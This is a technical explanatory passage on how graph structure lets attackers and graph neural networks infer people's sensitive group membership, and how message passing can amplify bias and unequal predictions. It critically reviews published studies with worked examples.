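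The threshold also has a general form, which uses a matrix of the average number of friends that a member of each group has in each group. The square of the matrix's smaller eigenvalue, divided by the larger eigenvalue, must be more than 1. For two equal groups, this is the same condition as before. In the network of 80 majority and 20 minority members from the discussion of segregation indices, a majority member has about eight majority friends and one minority friend, and a minority member has about four of each. The eigenvalues are about 3.2 and 8.8, so the result is 1.14, just above the threshold. The theory describes very large networks, so it is a rough guide for one with 100 people.

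A small minority may be detectable even below the usual threshold. In *Recovering asymmetric communities in the stochastic block model*, Caltagirone, Lelarge and Miolane (2016) studied groups of different sizes whose members have the same average number of friends. They showed that when this average is large, the usual threshold is the true limit of detection as long as the smaller group makes up more than about 21% of the population. For smaller minorities, such as one of 20%, their result leaves open whether detection is possible below the threshold.

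Abbe's real-world example is a network of 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 American election. Using only the links between blogs, the best algorithms classify about 95% of them as left or right in the same way as a hand-made classification. When the block model is fitted to this network, the measure that was 1.14 for the 80/20 network is 7.8. The fitted model also meets the condition for exact recovery, so under the model a perfect sorting should be possible. The remaining errors suggest that the blogs don't quite follow the model, or that 1,222 of them are too few for the theory to apply exactly. Abbe also calls this dataset unusually well behaved, since its two camps are of similar size and clearly separated. The result is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms would do as well with groups that are small or mix more.

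### When some friends disclose theirs

The thresholds apply to an attacker who knows nobody's group. In most social networks, some people disclose their group, and then even weak segregation reveals something about the groups of others. In the network with *a* = 7 and *b* = 5, an attacker can't sort people into groups from the edges alone, but knowing that one of a person's friends is Catholic raises the probability that the person is Catholic from 50% to 58%.

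The 80/20 network allows a fuller calculation for a person whose own group is hidden but whose friends' groups are known. Of all the ties that minority members have, 49% lead to other minority members, compared with 11% of the ties of majority members. A minority friend is therefore about 4.3 times as likely to turn up among a minority member's friends as among a majority member's. For a majority friend, the shares are 51% and 89%, which gives a factor of 0.58. By Bayes' rule, each friend multiplies the odds of minority membership by the corresponding factor:

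$$\text{odds} = \frac{20}{80} \times 4.3^{\,\text{minority friends}} \times 0.58^{\,\text{majority friends}}$$

Suppose the person has four friends from each group. The odds that the person is in the minority then rise from 0.25 to about 9.8, which means the probability rises from 20% to about 91%.

A majority vote among the friends would miss this, because four against four is a tie. With three minority friends and five majority friends, the vote would pick the majority, but the calculation still gives a 57% chance of minority membership, because three minority friends out of eight is ordinary for a minority member and rare for a majority member. The vote fails because its cut-off of one half doesn't account for what is normal for each group. A classifier trained on people who disclose their group can learn a lower cut-off.

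For people with eight friends, the same figures imply that a strict majority vote would recognise 34% of minority members and leave another 27% tied. Requiring only three minority friends would recognise 84% but mislabel 5% of majority members.

All of these figures treat friends as independent pieces of evidence, which they often aren't. Someone whose colleague brings them to a choir with mostly minority members may gain four minority friends through that one contact. If those four together should count as only one friend, while the person's four majority friends are independent, the probability that the person belongs to the minority falls from 91% to 11%. The block model excludes such cases because it assumes that every edge forms independently once the groups are fixed, whereas in real networks a person's friends tend to know one another.

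### Friends of friends

The block model also assumes that all members of a group have the same tendency to befriend people in any given group. Altenburger and Ugander showed that this assumption is wrong for gender. In their 97 college networks, people had a slight average preference for friends of their own gender, but individuals varied more than chance would produce. Some people had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender. Altenburger and Ugander called this pattern monophily, "love of one", and found it statistically significant in every network.

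In Amherst College's network, which had almost equal numbers of women and men, 55% of women's ties and 51% of men's were to their own gender. The monophily index was 0.04 for both, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in people's underlying preferences, beyond the random variation that comes from having a limited number of friends.

Monophily makes people resemble their friends' friends without making them resemble their friends. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men have 80% female friends, and that everyone else has 20%. Friends then share a gender half of the time, as they would by chance. But two friends of the same person share a gender 68% of the time, because 80% of each person's friends are of one gender.

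To see whether this helps in practice, Altenburger and Ugander hid the gender of some students and predicted it from the rest. One method used the share of each gender among a student's friends. Another used the share among friends of friends, giving more weight to those connected through several mutual friends. Across the colleges, the second method worked considerably better than the first. A third method, called LINK, treats each person as a yes-or-no feature, such as "is friends with Maria", and learns which friendships point to which gender. It performed strongly at Amherst.

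Simulated networks supported the explanation. When Altenburger and Ugander included monophily but no homophily, friends' genders had no predictive power, while LINK and the friends-of-friends method still predicted gender well. With homophily but no monophily, all of the methods worked. Homophily is therefore sufficient for this kind of inference but not necessary, so an assortativity of zero doesn't show that an attribute is safe from it.

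These tests don't directly measure the risk to people who conceal an attribute themselves, because the study hid the gender of randomly chosen people. Those who conceal an attribute may differ from those who display it, and their friends may conceal it too.

### Attribute inference with graph neural networks

The number of connections a person has can also reveal their group. Abbe describes an extreme case in which 99% of people befriend one another at random and the remaining 1% have no ties. Anyone with a friend must then belong to the larger group. The differences are milder in real networks. For example, younger and older users of a social network tend to have social circles of different sizes.

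Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy Vulnerabilities*, combined this kind of clue with ordinary homophily in one measure, the generalized homophily ratio. For a person *i* and a relation *r*, it is

$$\text{GHRatio}_i = P\left(Z_i = Z_j \mid i \text{ and } j \text{ stand in relation } r\right)$$

where *Z* is the private attribute. If the relation is friendship, the ratio is just the local value for the sensitive attribute, which is 100% for Ana in the six-person network. The relation can also be "has a similar position in the network", which Yuan and colleagues judge by the number of ties. The other people with exactly two friends, like Ana, are Ben, Eva and Finn, only one of whom is Catholic, so Ana's ratio for position is 33%. Ana's friends give away Ana's religion, but the number of friends doesn't.

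Their attack trains one GNN on the whole graph and another on the small network around each person, then weights the two predictions by estimates of these ratios. They tested it on the Pokec and NBA datasets. The attacker knew the private attribute for only a random 10% of people, but had everyone's other features and all of the edges. For region and nationality, the score is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For age, the score is the percentage of people placed in the correct one of four age bands.

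| Hidden attribute | Features only | Graph convolutional network | Yuan and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, Pokec-n | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Region, Pokec-z | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Nationality, NBA | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Age band, Pokec-n | 54% | 65% | 67% |
| Age band, Pokec-z | 57% | 67% | 69% |

Adding the edges produces the largest improvement in every row. In the NBA data, an ordinary neural network, which doesn't use the edges, can barely tell American from overseas players, while a standard graph convolutional network, which does, can tell them apart fairly well. It is less clear how much position adds. On Pokec-n, the GNN that used the whole graph and the one that used the small surrounding networks each reached 0.88 for region, and combining them gave 0.89. Those small networks also contain the friends' features, so these results don't isolate what position alone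 reveals.

Yuan and colleagues' attacker needs some people in the target network to disclose the attribute. Song and Palanisamy (2026), in *Taipan*, removed this requirement. Their attacker trains GNNs on a separate network where the attributes are known, then adapts the GNNs to a target network where everyone's attributes are hidden. The attack infers several attributes at once (region, gender and age on Pokec). Song and Palanisamy split each dataset in half, training on one half and attacking the other. In two further tests, they took the training network from a different dataset.

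The table shows the share of people for whom an attack got every hidden attribute right, using GraphSAGE, a common type of GNN. The comparison attacks either guess each attribute from its overall frequency or train a separate GNN for each attribute.

| Training network | Target network | Guessing from frequencies | Separate GNNs | Taipan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, other half | Pokec-n | 22% | 49% | 57% |
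| Pokec-z, other half | Pokec-z | 18% | 49% | 56% |
| German Credit, other half | German Credit | 26% | 35% | 60% |
| Credit Defaulter, other half | Credit Defaulter | 42% | 50% | 54% |
| Pokec-n | Pokec-z | 19% | 37% | 35% |
| Credit Defaulter | German Credit | 35% | 39% | 33% |

With matching data, Taipan gets the full set of attributes right for more than half of the people. Song and Palanisamy say the attack remains effective when the data don't match, but their results only partly support this. When trained on one Pokec sample and used on the other, Taipan still does much better than guessing, though slightly worse than the simpler separate attacks. When trained on one credit dataset and used on the other, it does worse than guessing at getting the full set right, and its average AUC is 0.52. Results vary with other types of GNN, but the average AUC for this transfer never exceeds 0.54.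 An attacker therefore seems to need a training network fairly similar to the target.

Every attack in the study except guessing uses both features and edges, so the results don't show how much the edges contribute. The edges in the two credit datasets also aren't social ties.

### Whether a trained model adds to the risk

In both of these studies, the attacker uses their own GNN. When a company trains a GNN for another purpose, such as predicting defaults, the question is whether an attacker can learn anything more from access to that model. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023), in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*, tested this for black-box access, where the attacker can submit data and see the output probabilities but not the model's weights or internal representations.

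They compared two attacks that differ only in whether they use the model. The first fills in the hidden values by repeatedly spreading known values along the edges, a standard way of estimating missing data. The second starts in the same way, then submits the estimates to the model and keeps the one for the node on which the model is most confident, repeating the process until every hidden value is set. It relies on the idea that a model should be more confident when its input is correct. Any advantage the second attack has over the first measures how much the model leaks about the hidden values.

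For yes-or-no attributes, consulting the model gave no advantage when the attacker knew none of the sensitive values beforehand. Ignoring the model worked slightly better, by at most 4%. When the attacker already knew half of the values, consulting the model helped by 21% on Cora, the network of scientific papers. For numerical attributes, the attack that consulted the model did best on one dataset and worst on another. Olatunji and colleagues concluded that black-box access generally reveals no more than missing-value estimation.

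This doubt concerns the model rather than the network, since an attacker who spreads known values along friendships is already exploiting the connections. One of their findings does cast some doubt on whether the connections help an attacker. For yes-or-no attributes, the real edges gave attacks on the model no advantage over artificial edges between nodes with similar features, except on Facebook. Olatunji and colleagues point out that the 100 nodes they attacked in each dataset had few edges among themselves. Facebook was also the only one of the three datasets in this test whose edges are friendships, while the others use citations and similar spending.

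Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz raise a more general objection to such comparisons in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), which deals with ordinary tables of records without edges. Estimating missing values works well if the attacker has a sample that resembles the target data, which a real attacker may not have. In one of their tests, 52% of the people in the target data had the sensitive attribute. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's sample had it, estimation did worse than two attacks that query the model, each of which was right about 70% of the time. They also argue that an average over all records can hide groups for whom querying the model works very well. Olatunji and colleagues tested neither point in their graph experiments, so their conclusion holds for the average person and the kinds of attacker they simulated.

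### Which group is more exposed

Kabir and colleagues did measure a difference between groups. They trained models to predict whether a person's income is high or low, then attacked the models to find out whether the person is married. Across nine versions of the training data, they gradually strengthened the correlation between marriage and income among women and weakened it among men. The attacks were more successful on whichever gender had the stronger correlation. This identifies a cause of unequal exposure, but because they set the correlations themselves, it doesn't show that women or men are more exposed in general. The models were also trained on tables, which didn't include connections between people.

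Song and Palanisamy measured each person's exposure on graphs. Their attack succeeded more often on people with many ties and on people whose neighbours shared their attributes. If the same pattern held in the 80/20 network, the majority would be more exposed, because its members have slightly more ties and a much larger share of friends from their own group. But this infers a group difference from results for individuals, and the study covers only homophilic networks. The AUCs for region and nationality don't show which group is more exposed either, because each is a single score based on comparing pairs with one person from each group.

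In the model, an attacker who sees that a typical majority member has eight majority friends and one minority friend can be 99% sure that the person is in the majority. A typical minority member has four friends from each group, which lets the attacker be 91% sure that the person is in the minority. Without any information about friends, these probabilities would be 80% and 20%. Knowing their friends therefore multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 19 for the majority member and about 39 for the minority member.

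The rule that requires three minority friends out of eight shows the same contrast. It correctly classifies 95% of majority members and 84% of minority members. An attacker who knew nothing about anyone's friends would do best to guess that everyone is in the majority, which would misclassify only the minority members. Nearly all of the privacy lost through friendships is therefore lost by the minority, even though the majority is more exposed by raw accuracy.

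## How message passing changes the difference between groups

An attacker who counts a person's minority friends has to know which friends are in the minority. A GNN trained without the sensitive attribute doesn't receive that information. It uses averaged features, such as years in the current job, so it matters whether averaging makes the groups' features easier or harder to tell apart.

In the six-person network, averaging made the groups separable by a single cut-off even though it brought their mean job tenures closer together. This happened because the values within each group converged much faster than the means did. Averaging reduced the range of the Catholics' values from 4 years to 1.25 years, and the range of the Protestants' values from 4 years to 0.25 years.

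### A smaller gap and a smaller spread

Suppose that job tenure varies around a mean of μ₁ among Catholics and μ₂ among Protestants, with the same variance σ² in both groups. Averaging replaces each person's value with the mean of *m* values, namely their own and their friends'. If a share *s* of these values comes from the person's own group, a Catholic can expect a result of *s*μ₁ + (1 − *s*)μ₂, and a Protestant *s*μ₂ + (1 − *s*)μ₁. The gap between the groups becomes

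$$(2s-1)(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

Each value from the other group moves the average towards that group, so the gap between the groups shrinks unless all of a person's friends belong to their own group. Averaging also partly cancels out individual differences. If the *m* values are independent, their average has a variance of σ²/*m*.

The groups are easier to tell apart when the gap between them is larger relative to the spread. We can measure this separation by the squared gap divided by the variance. Averaging multiplies this ratio by (2*s* − 1)²*m*, so it makes the groups easier to tell apart if this factor exceeds 1.

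### The bias-amplification theorem

Jiang and colleagues proved a more general version that allows for groups of different sizes. In their model, friendships follow a stochastic block model with probability *p* within groups and *q* between them. Features follow a normal distribution, with a different mean for each group but the same covariance. Their measure of bias is an upper bound on the mutual information between features and group, which is the amount that the features reveal about the group. Bias grows after one round of averaging if

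$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2\,\min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) > 1$$

$$\zeta_1=(n_1-1)p+1+n_2q,\qquad \zeta_2=(n_2-1)p+1+n_1q$$

$$\nu_1=\frac{(n_1-1)p+1}{\zeta_1},\qquad \nu_2=\frac{n_1q}{\zeta_2}$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, and ζ is the expected number of people in an average, including the person themselves. The share of values from group 1 is ν₁ in the averages of group 1 and ν₂ in those of group 2, so ν₁ − ν₂ is the factor by which the gap shrinks. (These formulas follow the proof, because the preprint's statement of the theorem contains slips, including a ζ₀ that it never defines. The main text of a later version, by Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, leaves the theorem out.)

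In a network with two groups of 100 people, *p* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.02, a person has on average about 7.9 friends in their own group and 2 in the other. Averaging over the person and their friends therefore covers about 10.9 people, 8.9 of them from the person's own group. The gap between the groups shrinks to (8.9 − 2)/10.9, or 0.63 of its former size. Squaring this gives 0.40, and multiplying by 10.9 gives 4.4.

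| Within-group probability | Between-group probability | Sensitive homophily | People per average | Gap factor | Change in separation | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 80% | 10.9 | 0.63 | × 4.4 | 85% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 60% | 10.9 | 0.27 | × 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 60% | 20.9 | 0.23 | × 1.1 | 70% |

The last column shows how often the best cut-off would identify a person's group if the means started one standard deviation apart. Without averaging, it would be right 69% of the time. The second and third networks have the same homophily, but the third is twice as dense, which is enough to raise the accuracy above 69%.

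For two equal groups, some algebra turns the condition into

$$d\lambda^2 + 2\lambda > 1$$

where *d* is the average number of friends and λ the assortativity. The first term is the quantity that must exceed 1 for edges alone to reveal the groups of a large network. The second term arises because each average includes the person's own value, which always comes from the right group. In the third network *dλ*² is only 0.76, so averaging can make groups easier to tell apart even where the edges by themselves would be too weak to reveal them. With an assortativity of 0.5 or more, the condition holds however few friends people have.

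The condition can also hold when people connect mostly with members of the other group. Swapping the first network's probabilities, so that *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.08, gives 2.3. Most of a Catholic's friends are then Protestant, so the groups' means change places, but the groups remain distinguishable.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated networks, typically of 10,000 people with about ten friends each. Bias grew more in networks that were more homophilous, larger or denser, as the theorem predicts. It also grew more when the groups were closer in size, but this depends on which other properties of the network stay fixed. If the first network keeps its density and 80% homophily but its groups change to 160 and 40 people, the result falls from 4.4 to 0.7. Random mixing between groups of those sizes already gives about 68% homophily, so the network is also much less segregated. The earlier network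 of 80 majority and 20 minority members, where the minority's internal density is higher, gives about 1.7.

### What the theorem leaves out

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When groups have different numbers of friends, averaging leaves them with different spreads, which also helps reveal who belongs to which group. If members of one group have 20 friends and members of the other have 5, the second group's averages vary about twice as much, so an extreme value probably belongs to someone in the second group. The proof leaves out this effect. When the groups are of equal size, there is no such effect to leave out, so a result below 1, as in the second network, means that bias falls in this model.

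Other simplifications make amplification look stronger than it is. The variance formula treats everyone in a group as having the same mix of friends, but in a random network some Catholics have mostly Protestant friends by chance. Lin et al. (2023), in *BeMap*, study amplification through the balance of groups in each node's neighbourhood. If the means start one standard deviation apart, counting the variation in both the mix and the number of friends lowers the first result from 4.4 to about 3.6 and the third from 1.1 to about 0.9, so the third network no longer amplifies the difference.

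The assumption that friends' features are independent, given their groups, matters even more. Friends often work in the same trade or live on the same street. If the features being averaged have a correlation of 0.1 beyond what people's groups explain, the three results become 2.2, 0.40 and 0.38. Doubling the density then no longer helps, because additional friends add little new information.

Edges in the model depend only on groups, so if both groups have the same feature distribution, the expected gap is zero before and after averaging. But averaging can create a gap when edges also depend on the features, as in Dong and colleagues' artificial network of high-scoring men and low-scoring women.

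The theorem covers one round of averaging without trained weights or a non-linear function. It describes what information reaches the trained part of a GNN, which might not use it.

### When one cut separates everyone

The same averaging is why GNNs work well. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021) studied almost the same model in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, but their two groups are the classes to be predicted. They asked when the data are linearly separable, meaning that a single straight cut through feature space puts every labelled node on the correct side.

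Each node in the model has *k* features, each with variance 1/*k*. Without the graph, linear separation almost certainly fails if the distance between the class means is of order 1/√*k* or less. After one round of averaging, it almost certainly succeeds if the distance is somewhat more than 1/√(*kD*), where *D* is the expected number of neighbours. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, classes whose nodes have 100 neighbours can therefore be about ten times closer together and still be separable. Below the new threshold, even the averaged data are not reliably separable.

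The proof uses the same two effects. Averaging multiplies the distance between the means by (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*) and reduces the variance in proportion to the number of neighbours. Baranwal and colleagues require that the first factor stay bounded away from zero and that the number of neighbours grow faster than the squared logarithm of the network's size. Under these assumptions the quantity in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues grows without limit, so the result covers only networks that exceed the amplification threshold by a wide margin. Baranwal and colleagues also note that averaging can do harm when the features are clean and the edges are noisy.

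Real social networks may be too sparse for this result to describe them closely. Pokec-n has 66,569 users and 729,129 edges, an average of at most about 22 ties per person, whereas the squared logarithm of the number of users is about 123. Ties are also spread unevenly. *A Metadata-Driven Approach to Understand Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Mei and Ma, 2023) extends the analysis to networks where some nodes attract many more edges than others, but proves separability only for nodes whose tendency to form ties exceeds a threshold. The average remains noisy for people with few friends.

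Li and colleagues tested this on artificial networks of 5,000 nodes with an average of 30 ties each. They varied only how unequally the ties were distributed, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every node has the same number of ties. As the coefficient fell from 0.91 to 0.08, the score of a graph convolutional network rose from 0.80 to 0.95. A neural network that did not use the ties scored between 0.60 and 0.76, with no clear trend.

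The same mathematics applies whether the two groups are good and bad payers or Catholics and Protestants. Averaging makes two groups easier to tell apart if edges tend to connect members of the same group and the groups' features already differ. If friendships follow religion more closely than repayment, message passing strengthens the distinction between religions more than the distinction between good and bad payers.

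### More layers

A second layer averages the averages. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, followed the two effects over many layers, calling the shrinking gap "mixing" and the shrinking spread "denoising". After *k* layers, the gap is about

$$\left(\frac{p-q}{p+q}\right)^k(\mu_2-\mu_1)$$

With *p* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.02, the difference between groups falls to 60% of its original size after one layer, 36% after two, 22% after three and 13% after four. Denoising slows down much sooner because it requires adding new people to the average. Someone with ten friends may have nearly a hundred friends of friends, but in a network of 200 people two or three steps reach almost everyone, so further layers mainly mix the groups.

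In sufficiently dense networks of *N* nodes, the turning point comes after on the order of log *N*/log log *N* layers, which grows very slowly with *N*. For a million nodes, Wu and colleagues give a value of about 8 using base-10 logarithms, while natural logarithms give about 5. The result fixes only an order of magnitude, so neither number should be read as the exact depth a GNN should have.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a deep enough GNN forgets people's groups. Any set of node values can be written as a sum of patterns, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian matrix, and smoothing makes each pattern fade at its own rate. Patterns in which friends have very different values fade quickly. In a segregated network, few friendships connect Catholics and Protestants, so the pattern "one value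 for Catholics, another for Protestants" fades slowly, or never if no friendships connect them.

The two analyses are compatible. The gap between groups shrinks in absolute terms, but most other differences between people shrink faster, so group membership can dominate what remains. Even a feature unrelated to religion will, by chance, contain a little of this slowly shrinking group difference. Wu and colleagues' classifier uses a fixed cut-off halfway between the expected means. In their analysis, the variance that remains indefinitely eventually becomes a shift shared by all nodes. A model that fits its cut-off to the actual network can remove this shift, so it might still recover the groups at depths where their formula predicts failure.

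In practice, deep GNNs do lose accuracy, though Wu and colleagues found that this is partly because deep networks are hard to train. Few studies have directly measured how the gap in predictions between groups changes with the number of layers, so most of what is known about how depth affects fairness comes from theory.

### Distinguishable groups and unequal predictions

Even a large increase in separation need not make predictions more unequal. Kariotakis and Konar show this most clearly for node regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of a node's final features. The difference between the groups' average predictions is then at most the gap between their means multiplied by the size of the weights, a limit that does not depend on the spread within the groups. Averaging over neighbours shrinks the gap between the means, so with fixed weights it lowers this limit,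 even when it makes the groups easier to tell apart.

Averaging brings the groups' mean scores closer together, but it can widen or narrow the gap in yes-or-no decisions, depending on the cutoff. Suppose the groups' scores have means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the first network changes the means to 0.18 and 0.82 and the standard deviation to about 0.30. If a bank approves everyone above 0.5, it approves 31% of one group and 69% of the other before averaging, and 15% and 85% afterwards, so the statistical parity gap grows from 38 to about 70 percentage points. If it approves everyone above −1, the rates are 84% and 98% before averaging and practically 100% for both groups afterwards, so a gap of 14 points disappears.

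Averaging changed the separation by the same amount in both cases. Its effect on decisions depended on where the cut-off was, and in a trained model it would also depend on how much weight the model gives the feature.

For classification, Kariotakis and Konar bound the difference in average predicted probabilities between groups by the sum of two terms, one for the gap between the group means and one for the spread within groups. Less spread therefore tightens their bound, whereas it increases bias in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues. The results are compatible because Kariotakis and Konar bound how differently a model with given weights treats the groups on average, while the theorem of Jiang and colleagues concerns how much a model could learn about the groups.

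### GNNs compared with networks that ignore edges

The most direct way to test the effect of message passing is to train a GNN and an ordinary neural network on the same features and compare their gaps. Jiang and colleagues did this with two-layer models, and a later version of their paper added JKNet, a GNN that combines the outputs of several layers. The table gives the statistical parity gap in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs. The models predict field of work on Pokec, where the groups are regions, and above-median salary on NBA, where the groups are nationalities.

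| Model | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | NBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no edges | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 0.9 | 22.4 ± 1.9 |
| Graph attention network | 2.4 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 2.2 | 20.1 ± 16.2 |
| Graph convolutional network | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 23.7 ± 2.7 |
| SGC (simplified convolution) | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 22.6 ± 3.9 |
| APPNP (keeps adding the original values) | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.3 | 26.5 ± 3.3 |
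| JKNet | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.9 ± 2.1 | 27.8 ± 8.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that many GNNs are less fair than the ordinary network on all three datasets. The Pokec results tend to support this, since nine of the ten GNN averages are higher. But results vary widely between runs, and the ranges of one standard deviation around the averages overlap in all but three of the fifteen comparisons. The exceptions are SGC and APPNP on Pokec-z, and the graph convolutional network on Pokec-n. JKNet's smaller gap on Pokec-z is not clearly an improvement, because its accuracy there was 67%, compared with 70% for the ordinary network.

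On NBA, the ordinary network already has a gap of 22 points, so most of the inequality is present without any edges. Three of the five GNNs have a smaller equal opportunity gap than the ordinary network. The data covers only about 400 players, so a few predictions can noticeably change these gaps.

The size of the Pokec gaps is more informative than their ranking. If the two regions in Pokec-n were equal in size and the theorem's assumptions held, one round of averaging would multiply the separation between them by at least 10. Yuan and colleagues confirm that a GNN trained to infer region in Pokec-n does far better than a network without edges. Yet when GNNs predict field of work, the parity gap rises by only about 0.4 to 2.2 points. Most of the information about region in the edges apparently has little effect on the prediction.

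No single architecture is the least fair in more recent comparisons. Song and Palanisamy measured fairness gaps before running their attribute inference attack. On German Credit, the graph convolutional network was much more biased than other GNNs. On Pokec-z, GraphSAGE had a large gap for one sensitive attribute and much smaller gaps for the others, so the same trained model can look fair or unfair depending on the attribute checked.

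### Designs for homophilous and heterophilous graphs

A graph convolutional network averages a node's features with those of its neighbours. This suits homophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to share a label. In heterophilous graphs, neighbours often have different labels, so designs for these graphs keep the node's own representation separate, for example by concatenating it with the neighbours' average. Later layers can then rely less on the neighbours.

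Loveland, Zhu and colleagues compared three GNNs of the first type with four of the second in *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022). They generated networks of 1,000 nodes and 10,000 edges, varying label homophily and sensitive homophily separately from 0.1 to 0.9. In one set of networks, labels were independent of the sensitive attribute, so a gap between the groups could not reflect a real difference in their labels. They then sorted nodes by the make-up of their neighbourhoods.

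The heterophilous designs had smaller parity and equal opportunity gaps than the homophilous ones in nearly all types of neighbourhood, and predicted labels at least as well. Their advantage was greatest where at least 80% or at most 20% of a node's ties were within its own group. This fits the squared factor in the theorem, which makes strong avoidance as revealing as strong preference. The homophilous designs also did badly where label homophily and sensitive homophily differed; there, the parity gap worsened by 18% and the equal opportunity gap by 35%.

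In a second experiment, Loveland and colleagues kept sensitive homophily high while weakening the link between features and group, from full strength, where the features encoded the group explicitly, to zero, where they contained nothing about it. At a quarter of full strength, most of the homophilous models' gaps had stayed the same or fallen by only a couple of per cent. The theorem may explain this. With 20 friends per person and 90% of ties within the group, one round of averaging multiplies separation by about 14, and so multiplies the gap between group means, relative to the standard deviation, by 3.7. After averaging, a feature at a quarter of full strength therefore reveals almost as much about the group as an unaveraged one at full strength. Removing most of the group information from the features may therefore achieve little if the edges can restore it.

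These results support the idea that design matters, but they don't show which part of a design is responsible, because the study averages over several models of each type. The artificial features, as described, also depend only on the sensitive attribute. Real features usually contain information about the label too, so a model needs to rely less on group differences.

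## Unequal predictions about people

A bank's model may treat Catholics and Protestants alike even if message passing makes them easy to tell apart. Whether it does depends on the labels it learns from and on how it uses the difference between the groups. Predictions can also become unequal without the model identifying anyone's group.

### From distinguishable groups to unequal decisions

*Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained on segregated networks learn a spurious correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label, because members of a group get similar representations. In the paper's illustration, five members of one group form a cluster and the model predicts the same label for all of them.

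This argument assumes that the representations carry information about the group, that the label correlates with the group in the training data, and that the model uses that correlation. Homophily supports only the first assumption.

Suppose that 100 Catholics and 100 Protestants have friends only of their own religion, so their representations reveal everyone's religion. In each group, 60 people would repay a loan. Four-fifths of the good payers have a high income, compared with one-fifth of the others. Each group then has 56 high earners, 48 of whom (86%) would repay. If the bank requires at least an 85% chance of repayment, it should approve the high earners, and knowing an applicant's religion changes nothing. It approves 56 people in each group, so the parity gap is zero even though the groups are perfectly distinguishable. (A model trained on only a few dozen people might still give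 religion some weight because of a chance correlation.)

Now suppose that 70 Catholics and 50 Protestants would repay, including 90% of the 62 Catholic high earners and 80% of the 50 Protestant high earners. A model that ignores religion estimates that 86% of all high earners would repay, and approves them all. The parity gap is 12 percentage points, but the equal opportunity gap is zero because the model approves 80% of those who would repay in each group. A model that uses religion approves the same Catholics but no Protestants, which raises the parity gap to 62 points and the equal opportunity gap to 80. If the bank required only a 75% chance of repayment, both models would approve the same people.

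### Unequal predictions when group and label are unrelated

A parity gap can also arise when group and label are uncorrelated. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, generated Syn-1, a network of 5,000 nodes in which the four combinations of group and label are equally likely. Their edge probabilities imply that about 68% of edges stay within a group, compared with 50% under random mixing. An ordinary neural network, which doesn't use the edges, had a parity gap of 1.8 points. A graph convolutional network, which does, was more accurate (87% against 79%) but had a gap of 11.0 points.

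The likely cause is a difference in connection density. Nodes with label 0 have about 17 neighbours on average in group 0 but only about 11 in group 1. Averaging over more neighbours reduces noise, and the graph convolutional network classified 95% of label 0 nodes correctly in group 0 but only 79% in group 1. For label 1, group 1 has the advantage because its nodes are more densely connected. The model's errors therefore give group 1 too many predictions of label 1 and group 0 too few.

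*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) provides a possible real example. Sasaki used YAGO, a database of facts about people, places and other things, to build a network of people joined by relationships such as parent and child. The task is to tell people in politics, government, education and academia from those in arts and entertainment. The sensitive attribute is whether a person comes from a Western country. It is almost unrelated to the label, since 49% of people from Western countries and 47% of the others belong to the first category. Yet a graph convolutional network had a parity gap of 24 points and an equal opportunity gap of 33. At least 87% of the edges join people from the same group, compared with about 67% under random mixing. But Sasaki didn't test a network without edges, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the connections.

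### Unequal rates and unequal accuracy

A model can have a large parity gap even if it is equally accurate for every group. In the Sport dataset of Qian and colleagues, the nodes are professional basketball and baseball players, the edges are Twitter follows, and the model predicts each player's sport. About 92% of white players and 7% of Black players play baseball, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 86 points.

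The graph convolutional network was 95% accurate and had a parity gap of 81 points, while the ordinary network was only 67% accurate and had a gap of 30. But the equal opportunity gap fell from 9.0 points without edges to 3.5 with them. Eliminating the parity gap here would require deliberate errors. Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge this kind of loss of accuracy when the sensitive attribute correlates with the target.

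The opposite happened in a network that Sasaki built from Wikidata, another knowledge graph. The task was to predict who is a politician, a label that applies to 77% of the men and 21% of the women. The graph convolutional network had a parity gap of only 2 points. But its accuracy was 67%, the same as the share of politicians among the labeled people, so it probably predicted that nearly everyone was a politician. That prediction would be correct for 77% of the men and 21% of the women. A method designed to reduce unfairness reached 73% accuracy, with a parity gap of 21 points. As Kariotakis and Konar warn, a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee that a system is equitable.

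### People with unusual neighbourhoods

Accuracy can also vary with local homophily, the share of a person's neighbours who have that person's label. Suppose good payers have an average score of 1 on some feature and bad payers −1. If 80% of a good payer's friends are good payers, the friends' average score is 0.6. If only 20% are, it is −0.6, the same as for a bad payer whose friends are 80% bad payers. A model trained mostly on people whose friends share their label will probably misclassify this good payer.

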